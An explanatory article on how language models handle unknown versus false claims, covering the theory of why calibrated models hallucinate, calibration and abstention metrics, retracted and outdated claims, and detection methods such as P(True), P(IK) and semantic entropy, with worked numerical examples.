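# How AI models represent what they do not know and what they have been told is false

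## Not knowing a claim and knowing it is false

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are neural networks that predict text. People use these chatbots to look up facts, summarise research and draft documents, but the sentences they produce are equally fluent whether true or false. A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact although it is false or unsupported. Some hallucinations arise because the model never learned the answer, and others because it learned a claim that later turned out to be false.

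OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that when OpenAI staff asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The date was probably absent from its training text, or too rare there for the model to learn. By contrast, the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism appears many times in the training text of any model trained on a large web corpus, often next to its denial. A 1998 paper in *The Lancet* suggested a link, but large studies in several countries then found none, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010.

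"I don't know" is the right answer about the birthday. About the vaccine it would be a failure, because the answer is no.

### Accepting, rejecting and suspending judgement

Philosophers traditionally distinguish three attitudes to a claim: belief, disbelief and suspension of judgement. Suspension is more than the absence of an opinion. *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts* (del Rio, 2022) points out that neither rocks nor people who have no concept of God are agnostics.

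*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) applies the scheme to models. Write φ for a claim, ¬φ for its negation and K for what the model learned in training. The claim is true for the model if P(φ | K) reaches some threshold, and false if P(¬φ | K) reaches a separate threshold. If neither probability reaches its threshold, the claim is neither true nor false for the model. A model therefore rejects a claim only if it gives enough support to the negation. A model may give no support to "Bissau is in Congo" because it learned that Bissau is somewhere else, or because its training text never mentioned Bissau.

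Del Rio argues that suspending judgement on a claim cannot be represented as giving it a probability at or near 0.5, although that is the obvious place for it when the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to one. Suppose a large lottery has one more winning ticket than losing tickets. The chance that a given ticket wins is slightly above 0.5, and its holder should still suspend judgement. A wider band would cover the lottery, but del Rio adopts an argument from the philosopher Jane Friedman that no band short of the whole range between 0 and 1 is wide enough. Suppose someone has no evidence about ten unrelated claims and gives each a probability of 0.5. The probability that at least one is true is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.999, and the probability that all are true is about 0.001. Yet the person has no evidence about "at least one" or "all" either, so suspension ought to be permissible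 there too. One can object that someone who really treats the ten claims as independent coin flips does seem to have a reason to expect at least one to be true, but this objection does not affect the lottery case.

A more practical problem with 0.5 is that very different evidence can lead to it. Hill (2019) describes two urns of black and white balls. An observer has seen two draws from the first urn, one of them black, and a million draws from the second, half of them black. The probability that the next ball is black is one half for both urns. The balance of the evidence is the same, but its weight, meaning how much of it there is, is far greater for the second urn.

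Some philosophers therefore represent belief by a set of probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), a coin known to be fair gets the set {0.5} and a coin of unknown bias gets the whole interval from 0 to 1. Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference already shows in how the probability changes, since a head shifts it a lot on the first toss but barely after a hundred tosses. That seems right, but it means that the difference can be seen only by tracking the probability over time. An interval may also be wide despite plenty of evidence, for example when two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased.

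Software often represents ignorance and evenly balanced evidence with the same number. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026), an experiment in which models simulate people's opinions, defines 0.5 in its prompts as "maximally uncertain or evenly balanced". *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) computes confidence from the margin between a score for supporting evidence and a score for contradicting evidence. The paper acknowledges that this margin is near zero both when the two scores are near zero and when they are both high. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) avoids the problem by using a distribution over probabilities, which is narrow around 0.5 for balanced evidence and spread out for ignorance.

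### What a model's probabilities are about

The probabilities a language model produces are probabilities of text. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) explains that the model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. During pretraining, the model does this across an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm compares the output with the token that followed and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to make that token more probable. To generate text, software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. For example, "Who directed Fight Club?" yields "David", and the longer sequence then yields "Fincher".

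This training process does not label statements as true or false. The model learns which texts are common, including myths that people often repeat.

Fine-tuning further adjusts a model's weights using a smaller, chosen set of texts or tasks, such as example conversations. Developers can use it to train a model to decline questions it cannot answer. The context is the text a model receives when it is used, including the user's messages and any documents a search tool has fetched, and it does not change the weights. A correction to the vaccine claim can reach a model through its pretraining corpus, fine-tuning or the context, but a correction that appears only in the context is no longer available to the model once that context is removed.

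The probability of a sentence as text can be very different from the probability that it is true, as Keeling and Street show with some arithmetic. The text probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so fifty words at 0.8 each come to 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000014, but that doesn't mean the sentence is almost certainly false. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) observed in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" may express the same answer and yet compete for the same probability, so the most likely string need not be the right answer. The false claim "vaccines cause autism" is also fairly likely text after "Scientists have rejected the claim that".

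A better approach is to turn the question of truth into a question about the next token. *Are language models rational?* (2024) proposes reading a model's degree of belief in a claim p as

cr(p) = P(Yes | Is it the case that p?)

Researchers also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask it the same question a hundred times and count how often it gives each answer. Keeling and Street doubt that any of these methods reliably tracks a model's degree of confidence, even if models have one.

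Later evidence is more encouraging for strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 differently worded prompts about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The cases came from kidney-disease screening, the deception game Werewolf and social science experiments. From a model's answers to some of the prompts, they inferred a single hidden number for each case and used it to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time. The probabilities that the models stated were also fairly good measures of the hidden number. A single number per case therefore predicts a strong model's current answers and choices fairly well.

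It may still miss how the model will respond to new evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this with coin tosses, where the correct behaviour is known exactly. An observer who starts with no preference among the possible biases and sees k heads in n tosses should give the next head a probability of

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give an estimate of 0.5, but one more head raises the first estimate to 3/5, or 0.60, and the second only to 22/43, or about 0.51. The researchers showed nine open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) 64 tosses, either written out one by one or summarised as counts. They then added sixteen new tosses and used the shift in each model's estimate to calculate how many tosses its earlier belief was equivalent to. The correct answer was 64, but the results ranged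 from 20 to 53 for the written-out tosses and from 9 to 151 for the summaries. The largest models came no closer than the smallest. When three of the models first reasoned in writing, which put the counts into the context, the results were 58 to 67.

The paper proposes that models hold an answer without the evidence for it, and re-estimate the weight of that evidence from the text in their context. This explanation fits the results well, but the experiment tested only beliefs formed in the context. When a model learned a fact in pretraining, the context contains no record of the evidence for it to re-read.

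Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether 16 open models, of roughly 3 to 14 billion weights, represent unknown claims differently from false ones. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The invented statements had a distinct signal. The directions for true and false were not opposites, whereas they would be if truth were a single scale. Probes trained only on true and false statements often classified the invented ones as true or false with high confidence. I would be cautious about the results for invented names, since Staakess is a strange string of letters as well as an unknown place, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for validation on more natural examples. A probe score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the model may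 be uncertain or the probe may be bad at telling the classes apart.

### Measuring confidence

A model that attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each of its answers is calibrated if the confidences match the success rates, so that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the two standard measures of the mismatch, and lower is better for both.

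The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome. With N answers, confidence cᵢ for answer i, and aᵢ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ − cᵢ)²

Expected calibration error (ECE) first sorts the answers into buckets of equal width by confidence. It then takes the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence in each bucket, and weights the gap by the bucket's share of all answers:

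ECE = Σ (|Bₘ|/N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bucket m, acc(Bₘ) the share of them that are right and conf(Bₘ) their average confidence. Take ten invented answers and five buckets, each 0.2 wide. Two buckets are empty, and the other three look like this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
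| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The squared errors add up to 2.18, so the Brier score is 0.218. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.20. This model is overconfident throughout. ECE depends somewhat on the choice of buckets, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bucket can cancel out.

Confidences can be calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs, the same confidence in 7 and the lower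 confidence in 2, so the AUROC is (16 + 3.5)/25 = 0.78.

Another model might also get five of ten questions right but give every answer a confidence of 0.5. Its ECE would be 0, meaning perfect calibration, but its AUROC would be 0.5, so its confidences would be useless for deciding which answers to trust. Its Brier score would partly reflect this, since it would be 0.25, worse than the overconfident model's 0.218. A model can also have a perfect AUROC and poor calibration. If it gives 0.99 to all its right answers and 0.98 to all its wrong ones, and half its answers are wrong, its AUROC is 1 and its ECE is 0.485.

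A model that can separate its right answers from its wrong ones can abstain, or decline to answer, when it is likely to be wrong. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the overconfident model answers everything, its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 50%. If it gives only the answers with a confidence of 0.9, coverage falls to 40% and selective risk to 25%. The model with a confidence of 0.5 in every answer can't reduce its selective risk this way, because any cut-off keeps all its answers or none.

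OpenAI's 2025 figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, illustrate this trade-off. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone. Its coverage was 99% and its selective risk 76%, against 48% and 54% for the newer model. Most of the drop in errors came from answering fewer questions. If the newer model had answered 48% of the questions at the older model's selective risk, it would have got about 36% of all questions wrong. The further fall to 26% came from a higher success rate on the questions it answered.

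### Refuted, retracted and outdated claims

All these measures work only if someone can mark the answers right or wrong. That is easy for a question about a birthday but takes more care for published research, because the status of a claim can change in several ways.

A claim is refuted when evidence shows it to be false, but a journal or an author can retract a paper for other reasons. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which issues guidelines for journals, describes retraction as a way of alerting readers to articles whose findings and conclusions "cannot be relied upon", which is weaker than calling them false (quoted in MDPI's *Amending the Scientific Record*). *Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science* lists COPE's grounds for retraction, which include unreliable findings, but also plagiarism, redundant publication, legal issues, unethical research and compromised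 peer review. Revised guidelines of September 2025 tell journals to retract work whose authorship they cannot verify, according to Library Learning Space's *COPE issues revised retraction guidelines addressing paper mills and third-party involvement* (2025). A small error that doesn't affect the conclusions calls only for a correction, according to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*.

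A paper retracted for plagiarism may be correct in every sentence, and the findings of one retracted as a duplicate still stand in the original. MDPI's *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026) lists image or data manipulation as the third most common reason for its retractions in 2025, at 15%. Even faked data do not show that the opposite of the paper's claim is true. If someone invents data in which a drug works, the retraction leaves readers knowing only what they knew about the drug before the paper appeared, and the drug may still work.

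In terms of the two thresholds, a retraction lowers the support for a claim but does not by itself raise the support for its negation. The right attitude then depends on the remaining evidence. A model should suspend judgement if there is none, but it can still accept the claim if independent studies support it. The case for rejecting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism rests on large studies that looked for one and found none, and it would be just as strong if *The Lancet* had never retracted the paper.

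Outdated claims are a separate case. "The United Kingdom is a member of the European Union" was true until the end of January 2020, when it became false without anyone refuting it or having to withdraw it. A model that learned the sentence from older text needs to associate it with a date.

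## Why language models state things they never learned

Errors in training text cause some hallucinations, but a model trained only on true text would hallucinate too. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, imagine a post saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard trained on many such posts is right to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". If the same program writes a whole post, it combines a plausible person, dish and restaurant, and the result is almost certainly false. Pretraining makes a model good at predicting text, and people then use it to make statements.

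Kalai and Vempala proved a lower limit on how often a calibrated pretrained model hallucinates facts that follow no pattern, such as who ate what. The limit is roughly the fraction of such facts that appear exactly once in its training text. Their setting had no prompts or "I don't know" answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added both in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and derived the result from a more general link between generating statements and judging them.

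### From generating statements to classifying them

A finite set of plausible texts is divided into valid texts, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text is assumed to contain no errors. A language model gives each text x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text in E.

The same model can also serve as a classifier. Suppose someone sets it a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The classifier accepts a text as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. Its misclassification rate, err_iiv (for "is it valid"), is the share of items it gets wrong. Theorem 1 connects the two rates:

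err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often texts that the classifier accepts occur in the training distribution and how often the model generates them.

The factor of 2 applies to both kinds of mistake the classifier can make. Each error it accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the valid texts it rejects make up a share r of the training distribution, they make up r/2 of the test. A calibrated model gives low-probability texts, taken together, the same share r of its output. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.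 The rest of r consists of errors, so the model again generates errors at about twice the rate of the classifier's mistakes.

A single unknown birthday is enough to check the formula. There is one right date and 364 wrong ones, and a model that never saw the birthday might give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the right date, which makes err_iiv 0.5. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate, 364/365, is higher by less than 0.00001.

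Theorem 1 uses calibration in a different sense from Brier scores and ECE, which measure how well a model's confidence matches its correctness. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls that match semantic calibration, and uses "probabilistic" for whether a model's samples follow a given distribution. The δ in Theorem 1 is closer to the probabilistic kind, since it compares the model's text with the training text without measuring how sure the model is of an answer.

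Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model generated its high-probability texts too often, scaling their probabilities down a little would improve its predictions of the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the training loss under this rescaling, so it is zero when the loss is at a minimum. This holds only if the model is flexible enough to make such adjustments, which seems a safe assumption for large networks.

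### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 matters most where classification is hard. A model can learn spelling patterns from examples, but if a birthday is missing from the training text, the model cannot infer it from other people's birthdays. Predicting the error rate for birthdays therefore requires estimating how many are missing.

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a biologist catches 100 butterflies, and 12 of them are the only ones of their species in the catch. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 12%. This is because if the biologist set aside one of the 100 at random, the chance that none of the other 99 belonged to its species would be exactly 12%. Statisticians call the total probability of everything not yet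 seen the missing mass.

For language models, the corresponding number is the singleton rate, sr. It is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. Examples that say "I don't know" do not count as answers. Kalai and Vempala call almost the same quantity the monofact rate. Theorem 3 covers questions whose answers are random and unrelated to each other. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model with

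err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The fraction with √N allows for chance in the sampling of the training text.

The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats an unseen birthday as if it were picked at random after training, since the training text has no information about it. If the classifier accepts a share q of all dates, it wrongly rejects the true date with probability 1 − q and wrongly accepts a random false one with probability q. The test contains true and false dates equally often, so the misclassification rate is one half whatever q is. Doubling this rate gives 1, so the whole missing mass turns into errors.

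Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 0.20. Subtracting the wrong-answer term (2/364, or about 0.005) and the sampling term (about 0.015) leaves about 0.18, so a calibrated model will get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. This minimum is nearly exact, because the same theorem describes a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen, guesses uniformly among the dates for the others, and gets no more than about 20.1% wrong. With only 10,000 statements, the sampling term would be about 0.90, and the theorem would give no useful minimum.

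Country capitals are the opposite case, and models rarely get them wrong. Every capital appears many times in a large corpus, so the singleton rate is zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate.

The 18% error rate is an average that weights each question by how often it comes up in training, so Einstein's birthday counts many times. Users who ask mostly about obscure people can expect a much higher rate.

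In the theorem, adding more examples of "I don't know" to the corpus does not solve the problem, because a calibrated model abstains on each question as often as the training text does. People write "I don't know" when they themselves lack the answer, so these examples don't show what the model has failed to learn.

### Limits and rival explanations

A model can avoid all errors by answering every question with "I don't know", and Theorem 1 allows for this through δ. If 10% of the training text consists of abstentions, the classifier rejects the other 90% of valid texts, and 2 × err_iiv is 0.9. But the model abstains 100% of the time instead of 10%, so δ is also 0.9 and the theorem no longer sets a minimum error rate. The theorem therefore applies to models that have only been through pretraining. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable,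 since later training can reduce it, though the model becomes somewhat less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that reward guessing for the hallucination that remains after later training.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that under the assumptions of the 2023 theorem, almost any model that makes statements absent from its training text will make some false ones, calibrated or not. Only a model that never goes beyond its training text avoids this, such as one that always abstains or one that only recites that text.

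Invented references do not fit the singleton account well. Publishers and authors advertise their work, so even an obscure article usually appears on several web pages, and its singleton rate should be low. Yet OpenAI reports that when researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, none gave the right title or year. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor model, which represents facts badly however often they appear in its training data. Their simplest example is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it predicts the next word from "out of" alone. Its prediction is therefore the same whether the correct ending is "her mind" or "his mind", so it gets at least half of these cases wrong even with unlimited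 training data.

A large modern network has no such obvious defect, and Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer a more specific explanation based on limited memory. They treat the model as a store that must distinguish a set of random facts from a vastly larger set of plausible falsehoods. When space is short, one might expect it to forget some facts or become less confident about all of them. They prove that under the usual training loss, the best use of the space is to give high confidence to every fact and the same high confidence to some falsehoods. In the simplest case, a store that accepts every fact and also a share ε of the falsehoods needs

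log₂(1/ε) bits per fact

A model needs about 6.6 bits of memory per fact to accept only 1% of falsehoods as true. Each halving of that share takes one more bit for every fact, so removing the last few errors takes a lot of memory.

This result holds even if the model has seen every fact and is allowed to abstain, so it could explain invented references that the singleton rate cannot. Guo and Li found the predicted pattern in small networks trained on random strings and in larger pretrained models fine-tuned on ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Their explanation is weakest in assuming that memory is scarce in a model with billions of weights. Guo and Li argue that random facts compete for space with grammar, reasoning and other patterns that do more to reduce the training loss. This is plausible, but it does not establish that any particular invented reference came from a lack of space.

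Models sometimes give wrong answers even when they have stored the relevant facts correctly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes tests in which models took a shortcut to a wrong answer, although they could recall the facts when asked for them separately.

The theory also does not cover common false claims. Both versions assume that the training text contains no errors, and Das and Srivastava point out that the 2023 version has no other concept of truth. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text produces it, so a common myth such as the vaccine claim would also count as a fact.

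### Tests of the singleton prediction

Nobody outside the companies that build commercial models can count the singletons, or facts that appear only once, in their training text, so researchers have tested the prediction on data they control. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained the models on lists containing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and varied how often each list was repeated. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. It stayed well below the singleton rate because miscalibration also rose, which the theorem allows.

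They then fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, both older language models, on 10,000 invented biographies. Fewer singletons again meant fewer hallucinations. To test the role of calibration, they also repeated some examples, which makes a model overconfident about them. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. In GPT-2, repeating examples that late increased hallucinations. Repetition helped GPT-2 only at the start of training, when it cut hallucinations by 8 to 10%.

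These experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a lot between models and datasets, so they tested only whether the quantities moved together as predicted. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so the paper is a less independent check than it might appear.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object to the 2023 theorem's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, a new guess is almost certain to be wrong, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones. The assumption is reasonable for what people ate for lunch but not for chemistry, where known materials make some unknown ones much more likely than others. If each of a model's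 new guesses had a 50% chance of being true, the model would make, on average, one discovery for every hallucination.

The researchers fine-tuned two more recent models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose new materials and changes to DNA sequences. Both models gave more correct new answers when more of their training examples were singletons, meaning one of a kind. gpt-oss-20b also gave more wrong new answers on materials from the same database as its training examples. When it was trained on the same examples three or five times, its calibration worsened and extra singletons no longer led to more correct new answers. In the materials task, a singleton was a combination of chemical elements that appeared once, which is a looser category than a single fact. Even so, the results suggest that removing rare facts from training data could reduce a model's correct guesses as well as its false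 ones.

### Detecting hallucinations with and without labelled falsehoods

If models will produce some false statements, a separate program might catch them. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a program could learn to detect false statements from examples of true statements alone.

This setting has a list of possible worlds, each consisting of the statements that are true in it. One is the real world, but the detector is not told which. At each step, the detector receives a statement that is true in the real world, and every such statement eventually appears. It can also check whether a statement is true in any given possible world and whether the model would produce it. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates, meaning that the model produces at least one statement that is false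 in the real world. The detector succeeds if all its guesses are right from some step onwards.

In 1967, E. Mark Gold introduced the problem of language identification in the limit, in which a learner receives sentences from an unknown language and must eventually settle on the right language from a list. Karbasi and colleagues adapted this problem, replacing languages with worlds, and proved that hallucinations can be detected for exactly those lists of worlds from which the right one can be identified. Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which lists allow identification, and few do.

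A detector that is shown only true statements can never rule out a world in which more statements are true. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world 1 only statement 1 is true, in world 2 only statements 1 and 2 are true, and so on. In another world, every statement is true. The model being tested produces every statement. An adversary shows the detector statement 1 over and over. This might be world 1, where the model's other statements are false, so the detector must eventually guess that the model hallucinates. The adversary then adds statement 2 and repeats the first two statements until the detector makes the same guess again, then adds statement 3, and so on forever. Every statement eventually appears, so every statement is true and the model does not hallucinate, but the detector guesses infinitely many times that it does.

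Karbasi and colleagues use a different illustration, in which the true statements are the multiples of 1 in one possible world, of 2 in another, of 3 in a third, and so on. They claim that detection is impossible in this case, but they are mistaken, because the smallest number that has appeared so far eventually identifies the right world. This error does not affect the theorem.

In the simpler half of its proof, a learner has already identified the real world, so a detector can check the model's statements one at a time for any that are false in that world. In the other half, the learner uses a detector to identify the world. It discards every candidate world that lacks a statement it has already seen, then runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were a model's output. The detector flags the candidates that contain falsehoods, and the learner picks the first one on the list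 that passes both checks.

The difficulty disappears if the detector instead receives every statement, true or false, with a correct label. It then reports a hallucination when it finds a statement labelled false that the model produces. Any falsehood the model produces will eventually appear with its label, and the detector never raises a false alarm if the model produces none. This works for every countable list of worlds.

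Karbasi and colleagues see this as support for training with human feedback, in which people mark bad answers. The result shows that false examples can supply information that no number of true ones can. But a practical detector must recognise new falsehoods from their resemblance to old ones, while the successful detector here only looks statements up in a list that will eventually contain every falsehood. The theorem also does not establish how many labels are enough, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open what happens if some labels are wrong.

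The impossibility result is also less restrictive in practice than it sounds. It applies to a detector that must judge a model on everything it could ever say, so a single false statement makes "hallucinates" the correct verdict. A practical detector can be useful if it flags most of the wrong answers to the questions people ask. It can also use the model's probabilities, whereas the theoretical detector has access only to whether the model would produce a statement at all. Ordinary training text already includes labelled falsehoods, such as fact-checks, corrections and retraction notices, although only experiments can show whether a language model learns from those labels.

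## How a model's uncertainty can be read from its outputs and activations

A detector can estimate the uncertainty of a model in use from its token probabilities, by comparing several of its answers to the same question, or from its activations. Each method produces a score, and a developer can choose a threshold at which the model abstains.

### Token probabilities

The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. Multiplying the token probabilities penalises long answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T:

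mean probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

If each of fifty tokens has a probability of 0.8, the mean is 0.8. Calculating the mean takes only one answer and no extra training, but it requires access to the token probabilities, which companies do not always provide.

This signal becomes much less reliable after fine-tuning. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 trivia questions to five base models, which had only been pretrained, and to versions of them fine-tuned to follow instructions. The base version of Mistral-7B gave 2,475 answers with a mean probability of at least 0.95, and 4% of them were wrong. The fine-tuned version gave 5,499 such answers, and 25% were wrong. Across the five pairs, the fine-tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many of these confident errors but only 14 to 24% more errors overall, so the change was mostly in confidence rather than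 accuracy.

Huang and colleagues attribute part of it to preference training, which uses pairs of answers to train a model to make the preferred one more probable than the other. The training loss keeps falling as the gap between their probabilities widens, even if the model has no information about the subject.

In base models too, a low probability may only mean that the model could have worded the answer differently, as with "computer" and "PC".

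### Asking the model to judge itself

One way to avoid the wording problem is to show the model an answer and ask whether it is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method at Anthropic. The prompt contains a question, a proposed answer generated by the model, and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to option A. The model only has to choose between two letters, however long the proposed answer is.

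With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding twenty examples mainly improved calibration, rather than how well P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, more for short answers than for computer code or worked maths problems. The largest model, with 52 billion weights, was best at judging its own answers, but models of every size were worse at judging answers from larger models than from smaller ones, and they tended to rate their own answers as plausible.

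In a related test, replacing the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. This weakness matters for abstention. To choose "none of the above", a model must reject every other option rather than only compare the options with each other, as it would in an ordinary multiple-choice question.

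The paper also tested models fine-tuned on human feedback and found them badly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 means dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities, and it largely solved the problem. With two answer options, this makes every confidence less extreme but keeps the confidences in the same order, so it can reduce the calibration error but cannot improve the AUROC.

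P(True) requires a proposed answer, but Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each question and checked which were right. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an output to the model and fine-tuned the whole network to predict these labels at the last token of the question. The score estimates how often the model's answers to that question will be right.

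The AUROC of P(IK) for the largest model depended strongly on whether training had covered the type of question:

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Calibration transferred even less well. On the last-word test, the model trained only on trivia gave low scores to nearly everything. Its Brier score was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5.

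It is also unclear how far P(IK) measures a model's own knowledge, since a model could predict its successes by learning which questions are hard in general. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability but different pretraining text, and each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's. P(IK) also rose when they added a relevant source to the context, as it should. But a high success rate does not always reflect knowledge, since a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four by picking at random.

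### Comparing the meanings of several answers

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of its answers varies. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and used a second language model to group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The probability of a group c, P(c), is the total probability of the answers in it, rescaled so that all the groups add up to 1. The semantic entropy is then

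SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

If the token probabilities are unavailable, P(c) can be estimated as the share of sampled answers in each group, and the results are similar.

Suppose a model answers a question about someone's birthday ten times. Six answers give 3 March, three give 7 July and one gives 12 October. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

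Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. If all ten answers give 3 March, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0. Ten different dates give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If the model gave the same date in ten different phrasings, an entropy calculated from the exact wording would also be 2.30, wrongly suggesting that the model was unsure of the date.

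Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for an entropy based on wording and 0.70 for P(True). Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, which helps with new kinds of question. Its main drawback is computing time, since each question requires ten answers and many comparisons between them.

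The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the method put the answers into different groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely error. Long texts need extra steps, because two versions of a biography may mention different facts without disagreeing. For GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, the method split each text into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and compared new answers to those questions with the original claim.

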